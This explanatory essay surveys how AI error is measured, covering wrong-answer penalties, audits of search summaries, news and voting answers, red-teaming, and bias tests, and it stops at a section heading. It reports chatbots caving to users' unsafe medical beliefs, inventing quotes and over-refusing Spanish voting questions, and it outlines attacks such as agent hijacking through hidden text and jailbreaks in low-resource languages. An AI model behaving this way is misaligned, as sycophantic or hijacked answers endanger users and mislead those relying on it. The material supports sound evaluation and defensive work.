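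The paper proposes that the main benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in their instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent, and 9 at 90 percent. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, which doesn't fit its formula.) On average, a model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points by answering under the 3-point penalty and loses 1 point under the 9-point penalty.

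Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Stating the threshold inside each question is less common, and Kalai and colleagues think it matters a good deal. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score higher under one penalty and a bold one under another, and nobody can say which is better. Stating it lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Testers can then check whether the model does adjust by comparing its right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without having to interpret phrases like "fairly sure".

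The scoring scheme is still crude, as its inventors say. It gives every mistake the same penalty, whether the model is off by a day on a philosopher's birthday or on the deadline for fixing a problem with a ballot. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm, but the harm depends on who is asking and why.

### Current scores when mistakes cost points

A few benchmarks already penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions about business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Refusals count as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

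Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It got 79 percent of the questions right, so it must have got about 12 percent wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent. About 13 percent of its attempted answers were therefore wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which takes only the questions a model did not get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. For Fable 5.2 that is 12 out of 21, or 57 percent.

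Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4 percent of all the questions, about a third of Fable's share. It also got fewer right than Fable. Its net score was lower despite so few errors, which means its accuracy was at most about 65 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8 percent. It presumably answers few questions correctly and declines most of the rest, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

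Which of the big models is the better source depends on how much harm an error would do. Under the 9-point penalty, Fable's answers would have scored 79 − 108, or −29. Gemini 4 Carbon would have beaten that even if it had got only one question in ten right. Both models would probably decline more often if the instructions included such a penalty. A person settling a bet might prefer Fable, but a person with one chance to save her ballot should probably prefer the model that declines more readily when it doesn't have the answer.

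Accuracy alone can mislead a buyer. In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57 percent, but it came third on the net score, with 20, because it got about 37 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, 33.

Scores have risen quickly since then, and would have risen more if the newer version of the test hadn't dropped questions that had become too easy. When the benchmark first came out, only three models scored above zero. Memorization of published questions doesn't seem to explain the current scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

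Developers also publish hallucination rates, but these figures can change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the post in which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, the hallucination rate listed for the model changed from 4.2 to 2 percent, and the rate listed for its predecessor changed from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, but readers who saw the page at three o'clock and at half past five would have seen rates for the same model that differed by about a factor of two.

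Factual benchmarks mostly test what a model can recall. People more often use a finished product, which searches the web, follows the company's hidden instructions and shows links. Several outside groups have audited those products.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the machine-written summaries above Google's search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to find out how trustworthy they are. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the analysis covered 4,326 searches in two rounds. Gemini 2 wrote the summaries in the first round, in October 2025, and Gemini 3 in the second, in February 2026.

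*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, extracted the text from it and collected the passages that the links pointed to. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the answer key. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged sentence by sentence whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview.

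The share of correct overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent. According to the press reports, though, the share of correct answers that the links didn't fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Multiplying these out gives the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

- October: 85% × (100% − 37%) ≈ 54%
- February: 91% × (100% − 56%) ≈ 40%

So Google's summaries became more accurate while a reader's chance of getting a correct answer that she could confirm from its links went down.

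In Webb's own figures, which differ slightly, 37 and 56 percent are shares of all overviews, correct or not, on 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. On those questions, the share that was both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. In a larger February sample of 1,609 overviews, it was 39 percent. The fall is about 14 points either way. With only 158 questions, each percentage could easily be off by seven or eight points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

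Oumi's two measures also differ in strictness. An overview counted as correct if it got the fact in the question right, whatever else it got wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. To count as fully supported, an overview needed backing for every claim in it. The overviews averaged three claims each, and the cited passages supported 67 percent of all claims, so many answers whose main point had good support failed because of a single unsupported side claim.

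Some of the failures were misreadings of the source. Google found the right tourism website for a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. Asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organization's site, which lists him as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. A user who opened the link to that site would have seen the error.

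Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He said SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions, with fact-checked answers. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points, so mistakes in the answer key can't explain much.

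The objection that the test questions don't resemble ordinary searches is stronger. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary round, so SimpleQA is harder than ordinary searches. This undermines the most quoted extrapolation from the study, Search Engine Land's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which multiplies the error rate by Google's more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and that everyday searches, such as those about the weather, get wrong answers as often as SimpleQA questions do. The objection matters much less for the comparison between October and February, which used the same kind of question both times.

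Neither side answers The Decoder's point that nobody tested whether people would have done better with the ordinary list of links, and that websites contain errors too. A hurried reader using only those links might have got wrong answers more than 9 percent of the time.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Google's defenders and many readers also worried that one fallible AI had graded another. Checking thousands of overviews by hand would be too expensive, but people can check a sample of the grader's decisions to estimate how often it errs and correct the total.

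Say that the grader flags a share *m* of the answers as unsupported. It wrongly flags a share *f* of the supported answers (false alarms) and overlooks a share *u* of the unsupported ones (misses). If the true share of unsupported answers is *s*, then the flagged answers consist of the real cases it caught, *s*(1 − *u*), plus the false alarms, (1 − *s*)*f*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*m* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *u*).

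On a hand-checked sample of 25 accurate overviews, Webb reports no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. If these rates hold for whole answers and the grader flagged 56 percent of Google's answers, then every flag was correct, but the grader missed about 3 percent of the answers it should have flagged. The corrected figure is 56 ÷ 0.97, or about 58 percent, slightly higher than the grader's.

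A sample of 25 is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of, say, 10 percent. At that rate the corrected figure would be (56 − 10) ÷ 87, or about 53 percent, which is still more than half. The grader could also have become stricter between rounds, perhaps because Gemini 3 phrases things differently. If the true rate had stayed at 37 percent, the grader would have had to start wrongly flagging about 30 percent of the supported answers to reach 56 percent. Even a small hand check would probably have found a case or two.

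The formula assumes that the grader errs as often on the full set as on the sample, and that it saw the right evidence. Webb concedes that Google may give its model text from a page beyond the passage that the link points to. In that case, a patient reader could find support for some "unsupported" claims further down the page. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits when people worry about hallucination. Oumi's errors are easier to forgive than a hidden method would be, because other testers can repeat the procedure with another grader.

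### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used journalists to grade answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they asked the assistants 30 questions that had come from audiences, with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Some broadcasters added questions of local interest. The assistants gave more than 3,000 answers in total, and the main results are based on the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions.

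A journalist rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a slant that the source didn't have) and context. The rating for each criterion was no issues, some issues or significant issues. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind.

Sourcing was the largest problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent for accuracy and 14 percent for context. Much of this was due to Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, three times the rate of ChatGPT, the next worst. Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34 percent. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18 and 22 percent.

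Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. Weeks after Leo XIV became pope, three of the assistants still named Francis as pope when asked by at least one broadcaster, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. That answer was grounded in the narrow sense that Oumi's software checks, but its information was about 19 years out of date. A program that compares sentences with passages may miss this kind of error, which a human grader who reads the date catches easily.

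Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotes. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity altered a quote from the union's leader and apparently invented two more, attributed to the union and the city council.

The chatbots refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions. The broadcasters connect this with Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing. They also cite a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that chatbots declined 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when a good reporter would have explained the limits of what anyone knew.

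The BBC had run a similar test alone, on answers from December 2024, which provides some evidence of a trend. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two tests. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent. Nearly all of that improvement came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. The share of answers that mixed up fact and opinion fell from 12 to 3 percent.

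A drop of 14 points is too large to put down to chance, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. But it is an imperfect measure of progress, because the BBC used paid or business versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, and the method changed slightly. If the paid versions were better, which seems likely, the comparison understates the improvement. The models have also advanced a lot since then. At the time, ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash.

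The broadcasters have interests of their own. They fear losing readers to AI summaries, want more control over how AI companies use their work, and use the report to ask regulators for help. Deciding which problems were "significant" took judgment, and some of the evaluators were assessing how a competitor had treated their employer's journalism. On the other hand, they knew the stories, and anyone can confirm many of the mistakes they reported. The BBC has also found that just over a third of UK adults, including almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Even the accuracy problems alone, found in one answer in five, are hard to reconcile with that level of trust.

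### Questions about voting

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes the most recent of these audits, which is also the most relevant to voters. The audit was done for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. The consulting firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races in the 2026 midterms from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The firm took the wording of its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are close to what people type, which avoids the main objection to SimpleQA.

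In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote stated something outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent of the answers, the error could do damage by making someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. More than half of the wrong answers, then, would probably not have harmed the voter. Reporting harmful errors separately is good practice, and neither of the other audits does anything quite like it.

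Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors across the whole study. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32 percent of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. This high abstention rate doesn't look like well-judged caution, since Arizona's deadlines are the same whether someone asks in Spanish or English.

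McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic objected to the method because the researchers had run part of the test through an API, the interface software developers use to send questions to a model. Its spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there.

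This concern is fair in principle, because a company adds instructions to its public chatbot that a developer's program doesn't automatically receive. Anthropic had recently changed Claude's instructions on its own website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

The same argument arose in 2024, when about 50 election officials, journalists and other experts tested five models and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organizers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but said that many other apps are built on them. Meta called the results "meaningless" and told CBS News that the test had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that its public product mostly directed people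 to official sources when given the same questions.

Testers like developer interfaces (APIs) because they accept thousands of automated questions, which websites tend to block. Oumi had to disguise its software as an ordinary browser to get past Google's defenses. A sensible compromise is to run the full test through the API, put a random sample of the same questions to the public website on the same days, and publish both sets of answers. The nonprofit seems to have done something like this internally. If the comparison holds up, what Anthropic objected to explains little of Claude's error rate. Readers who can't see the comparison have to trust the nonprofit or discount Claude's figure somewhat.

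Even a correct answer may not give voters a good way to confirm it. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that AI products pointed people to their state's official election website in fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026.

### Why the headline figures don't line up

Side by side, the three audits seem to suggest that AI is worst at news and best at trivia.

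| | AI Overviews audit | News audit | Voting audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short factual questions selected for difficulty | 30 questions from news audiences | Common Google searches about how to vote |
| Products | One, February 2026 | Four, mid-2025 | Seven, October 2026 |
| What counts as failure | Wrong answer to the question asked | Significant issue on any of five criteria | Any outdated or inaccurate stated fact |
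| Failure rate | 9% | 45% | 13.9% |

Most of that impression comes from how each study defined failure. If Oumi had counted every overview that was wrong or not fully supported as a failure, the failure rate would have been 61 percent, and Google's summaries would look worse than the news answers. If the broadcasters had counted only accuracy, their figure would have been 20 percent. The definition can make a large difference. In a Forum AI study of four chatbots, nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections had a factual error, while 90 percent of the same answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

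Results depend almost as much on the questions asked. Leaving sourcing aside, the broadcasters found significant issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. An overall average therefore depends on how many questions of each sort the testers included, as well as on the mix of products. A voter who uses Claude or ChatGPT should care about that product's record rather than the average of seven chatbots.

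Comparisons within a single audit are much more reliable, because the questions, the grading and the definition of failure stay roughly the same. Oumi's two rounds can show that grounding got worse, and the voting audit can show that ChatGPT did better than Copilot in October, even if the percentages are inaccurate.

Separate audits sometimes cover subjects similar enough that their results can be used to check each other. The 13.9 percent in the voting audit is close to the 12 percent that de la Fuente and colleagues found for ordinary questions in English. The two teams worked independently, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone. A voter who asks a chatbot about her state's rules, knowing nothing else about the chatbot, can expect roughly one answer in eight to contain something false or out of date.

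## How red-teaming searches for failures

An error rate of one in eight on ordinary questions doesn't measure how the chatbot will respond if a voter insists on the old deadline, or if a patient keeps arguing for a dose his pharmacist warned him against. Somebody has to argue with the chatbot to find that out. Persistent arguing is one of the simplest methods of red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures.

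*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and security agencies later formed "red teams" to attack their own computer systems. The practice became widely known in AI in 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest public attempt to make chatbots misbehave.

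### A list of failures instead of an error rate

A red-teamer reads each answer before choosing her next message, whereas a benchmark gives every system the same questions regardless of its answers. If the chatbot refuses a blunt request but becomes less firm when she mentions her doctor, she will mention her doctor again. She is looking for the worst answer she can get, so her messages are far from a representative sample of what people ask. This produces a list of failures and the conversations that led to them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof".

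Repeated attempts alone can produce a failure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is about 98 percent.

Models that score well on a standard test can still fail when the questions are altered. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time questions in the style of a medical licensing exam. The median score was 86 percent. They then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let an attacking program alter them for up to five rounds, for example by adding a distracting story or a misleading hint. About 94 percent of the correct answers became wrong, and even the most resilient model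 failed on 69 percent.

Five independent attempts, each with a 43 percent chance of success, would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the figure doesn't mean that the models were wrong 94 percent of the time. Some alterations also made the exam harder, such as reversing a question to ask which treatment is *not* appropriate. This reversal was the most effective alteration, which is more useful to know than the 94 percent figure because it gives developers something specific to work on.

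### From a wrong dose to a permanent check

Suppose a company is about to release a health chatbot and wants to know whether it will stick to safe advice about painkillers. Many cold remedies contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), so someone who takes one with acetaminophen tablets can exceed the safe dose without noticing.

The team has to decide what it is testing and what counts as a failure. "Unsafe" is too vague. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) defined it as any element of an answer that could harm a patient who acted on it. They gave their graders examples, such as recommending salty broth that a parent might feed to a week-old baby. The team should also decide how to treat mixed answers. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's dangerous belief,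 even with warnings attached. Excessive caution can be a failure too. In a pilot, the US standards agency NIST (2025) counted it as a violation when an application withheld information it was supposed to give.

The next step is to choose the testers. A pharmacist knows which mistakes are dangerous, and people who treat themselves at home know the arguments such users make. The chatbot's developers are a poor choice if they work alone. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report the common criticism that in-house teams are not diverse enough and favor the developer's list of harms over problems users might name.

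Joy and Farhan's scripted conversations show one approach a tester might take. The user asks about an unsafe plan, then cites his own experience, his friends, and something he has read, and finally demands that the chatbot agree. In one conversation about doubling up on acetaminophen products, the model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns and then gave in to the user, despite instructions not to simply agree with users. A human tester, unlike the script, would adjust each message to the previous reply.

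When a tester finds a failure, she saves the whole conversation, along with the date, model version, settings and any hidden instructions. She also reruns the conversation several times, because models answer with some randomness. A failure that recurs in 6 of 20 reruns is much easier to investigate than a screenshot of one that happened once. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses reproducibility as a separate measure and includes an expert audit of a sample of findings to estimate how many are false alarms.

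Which failures to fix first depends on how severe they are and how easily they occur. A dangerous dose matters more than a confusing paragraph, and a failure that follows one mild objection matters more than one that takes an hour of trickery. There can be many more flawed answers than dangerous ones. Draelos and colleagues had doctors grade 888 answers from four chatbots of late 2024. Depending on the chatbot, they found problems in 21.6 to 43.2 percent of answers, but rated only 5 to 13 percent of all answers unsafe.

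Repairs often work only partly. In Joy and Farhan's tests, unsafe agreement fell from 58 to about 44 percent of answers when models were told not to give in. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put the correct answer in the model's hidden instructions. When a user then challenged a correct answer, models gave in 6.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.8 percent without this help. A repair can also cause new failures. A chatbot trained to hold its ground might reject a nurse's valid correction, so the team has to test for that too.

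Finally, the team repeats the original conversation. If the chatbot failed in 6 of 20 reruns before the repair, 20 reruns without a failure would be good evidence that the repair worked on that conversation, since a chatbot that still failed at that rate would pass all 20 less than once in a thousand times. The team also runs the conversation on every new version, because a later update could bring the failure back.

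*MedPRESS* is in effect a large collection of such checks, with 600 five-turn conversations and a safe position for each that a physician reviewed. Across 20 models, 5.9 percent of answers to the opening question agreed with the unsafe belief. That rose to 58.5 percent after the user cited personal experience, and to 75.7 percent by the fifth turn. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but it still agreed with the unsafe belief at some point in half of its conversations. If a patient has to argue a chatbot into agreeing with him, its agreement is therefore very weak evidence that he is right.

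A fixed check made from a known failure has the same weaknesses as a benchmark, because its wording never changes and developers can train on it. Pan and colleagues argue that published medical tests have become targets in this way, so their attacking program writes new versions on every run. A company needs the old checks to catch failures that return and new searches to find other failures.

### Experts, crowds and programs

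A company can hire specialists, recruit a crowd or automate the attack, and each choice tends to miss different failures.

| Testers | Coverage | Cost | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Deep within their subject, but few conversations | High per conversation | How laypeople ask and argue; problems outside their field |
| Crowd | Many backgrounds, languages and approaches | Recruitment, pay or prizes, and sorting the reports | Errors that only a specialist would recognize |
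| Programs | Huge numbers of variations | Low per attempt once set up | Failures that their designers didn't anticipate or their grader can't detect |

Expert time is scarce even in a well-organized study. Draelos and colleagues had fifteen physicians, enough for only one to judge each question, so they couldn't measure how often two doctors would disagree.

A crowd can try far more approaches. For NIST's pilot in autumn 2024, Kennedy and colleagues enrolled 457 people in an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser state falsehoods, and a television guide reveal spoilers. For example, NIST suggested trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Most people can see that this route is false, but most wouldn't recognize a wrong dose. In 111 of 741 judgments in NIST's first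 round of grading, even trained assessors couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

Larger contests have targeted AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents through malicious text hidden in content such as emails or websites. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 leading models tested. Attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common, so testers may learn more by targeting the most resistant model.

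Automated search runs in a loop. A generator, usually a language model, writes a message. The target, the system under test, answers it. A grader, often another language model, compares the answer with the definition of harm. If the answer is acceptable, the generator uses the conversation so far to write another message, and the loop continues until the grader finds a failure or the budget runs out. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated search for weaknesses in AI agents, generated successful attacks for no more than ten cents each on average. That figure doesn't include paying people to check the results.

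Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared automated and manual attempts at 30 security puzzles. Attempts that used automation succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for purely manual ones, though people working by hand were often faster on puzzles that needed creativity. The advantage is probably exaggerated. Few participants automated anything, and those who did may have been more skilled. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so persistence was part of the definition. They work for Dreadnode, which runs the puzzle platform.

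Their advice to let people devise strategies and programs carry them out is sensible anyway. Pan and colleagues' attacking program could alter the exam questions in only six ways, all chosen by people. Zhang (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, notes that automation can also spare testers from reading disturbing material. But Zhang warns that relying on it too much takes away the independence that makes human testers useful.

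### Vague definitions and scores that can't be compared

CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing whose participants agreed that the field had no established best practices for red-teaming. People use the term for very different things. Draelos and colleagues call their work red-teaming, but they asked each chatbot ordinary questions, once each and without following up, which is more like an audit. Readers can treat their figures as rough error rates for such questions, but they would be badly misled if they treated Pan and colleagues' 94 percent the same way.

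"Red-teaming" is a loose term, but that does less harm if testers publish exactly what they did, including the instructions they gave attackers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then varied the instructions for an automated attacker while keeping the attacker and its method the same. Across about 20,800 usable attempts on five models, attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent).

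That last result is awkward because a team needs a definition to grade failures. It may partly reflect other differences between the five sets of instructions that Feffer and colleagues adapted. If it holds up, a team could give the definition to its graders and examples to its attackers. Either way, an exercise may find few harms of one kind because its instructions directed attackers toward other kinds.

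The same model can score very differently in different exercises. GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe agreement at least once in 78 percent of its *MedPRESS* conversations, but in Ping and colleagues' study it abandoned a correct answer in only 0.4 percent of challenges. Users in that study objected once instead of four times, and the disputes were more about medical facts than about what a patient wanted to do. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers in that study, including its own, but this can't explain most of the gap, because Qwen2.5-72B scored 96 percent in *MedPRESS* and 9 percent in Ping and colleagues' study.

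Chouldechova and colleagues found similar problems in published comparisons of attack methods. In one, a new method appeared to beat an older one by 89 to 31 percent, but it had 392 attempts per request and the older one had only one. The grader can also distort results. If two systems both truly fail half the time, a grader that is 80 percent accurate on each can still produce failure rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. Some test sets also counted harmless requests as harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

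These faults are fixable. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the score measures, comparing like with like, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system. CSET also suggests attacking a version of the model without its safeguards, to see how much the safeguards contribute. These steps matter when somebody uses the score to argue that one chatbot is safer than another, but they aren't necessary if the company only wants to find and repair failures.

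### The model and the system around it

Majumdar and colleagues mainly object that AI red-teaming has become a hunt for flaws in models. They think red-teamers should question the whole project, from the decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement. In the painkiller example, a team that tested only the model could miss an outdated drug database, or an app that puts the dose warning below the part of the answer most people read.

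Their six recommendations are to examine how the parts of a system interact, combine red-teaming with ordinary testing, set up shared channels for reporting flaws, pass findings between those who test the model and those who study its use, plan for risks that arise only when components work together, and watch for changes in behavior over time. CSET similarly recommends testing whole systems where possible and supplementing red-teaming with limited releases that show how real users behave.

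There are good reasons to test models separately, since testers have limited time and a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. A red team that also had to examine management decisions, data contracts and retirement plans might run out of time before finding the wrong dose. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer neatly to AI. But patients rely on the finished app, so someone has to test it too.

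In a pilot, NIST tested complete applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and field tests, in which people used them for ordinary tasks, and scored each application's risk from 0 to 10. One travel adviser scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 under red-teaming and 2.36 in the field test, so the fixed prompts alone would have made it look much safer. A meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts (6.30) than under red-teaming (3.39). Its fixed prompts included a nut allergy and celiac disease, which suggests that a few well-chosen questions can expose problems that red-teamers don't happen to look for. The pilot was small and its scale was experimental, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another.

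### Findings that change nothing

A company can run an impressive red-teaming exercise and announce it without fixing any of the problems it found. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" if nobody tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks the fixes.

Red-team findings can also go unpublished. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise connected with NIST's program. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. In one case, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in languages such as Marathi or Gujarati. The researchers also reportedly found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to use. The government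 never published the team's report, as one participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

The work may still have done some good. Company representatives attended, so they could have repaired their systems without any public report. Other exercises have had visible results. Kennedy and colleagues describe a Singapore exercise covering nine countries and languages that produced data for new benchmarks, and say the government is following up on the weaknesses it identified. (It looked for cultural bias more than false information.)

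CSET would like companies to disclose enough about their red-teaming exercises for outsiders to judge them, and a standards body such as NIST to publish best practices. It also discusses making developers liable for harm, which would give them a stronger reason to test well, but notes that the harm from an AI answer is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open. Full disclosure can also help attackers if a flaw hasn't been fixed. A company could reduce that risk by publishing the type of failure, its severity and the result of the retest, but not the exact wording of the attack. A patient deciding whether to trust a health chatbot about doses needs to know whether the attack still works, but doesn't need its wording.

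## Testing for bias

In the October 2026 voting audit, chatbots left Spanish questions in three states unanswered more than twice as often as English ones. A voter who writes only in English would never notice this bias, and one who writes only in Spanish might assume that chatbots fail to answer everyone this often.

A low average error rate can hide bias. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 percent of voting questions wrong, and one voter in ten asks in Spanish and the rest ask in English. It could be wrong in 3 percent of its English answers and 23 percent of its Spanish ones, since 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5. Spanish speakers who relied on the published 5 percent would trust the chatbot far too much.

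Errors can also be mostly in one direction. If a company uses a chatbot to suggest salaries, and the suggestions are $900 too high about as often as they are $900 too low, the errors roughly cancel out over many hires, but they add up if the suggestions for women are usually too low. Each woman sees one plausible number, and to know that anything was wrong, she would need to see the number suggested for a man with the same résumé.

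### The paired test

A tester can make that comparison by giving the system two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as a name, a dialect, a language or the political direction of a request. Economists were using this method long before chatbots existed, by sending employers matched fictitious job applications. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers got in touch by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

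Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

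Only the pairs with different decisions carry information about a preference. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

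(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so 186 is overwhelming evidence that the names mattered. It is weaker evidence about why they mattered, because a name can also suggest education, income or citizenship.

### The impact ratio

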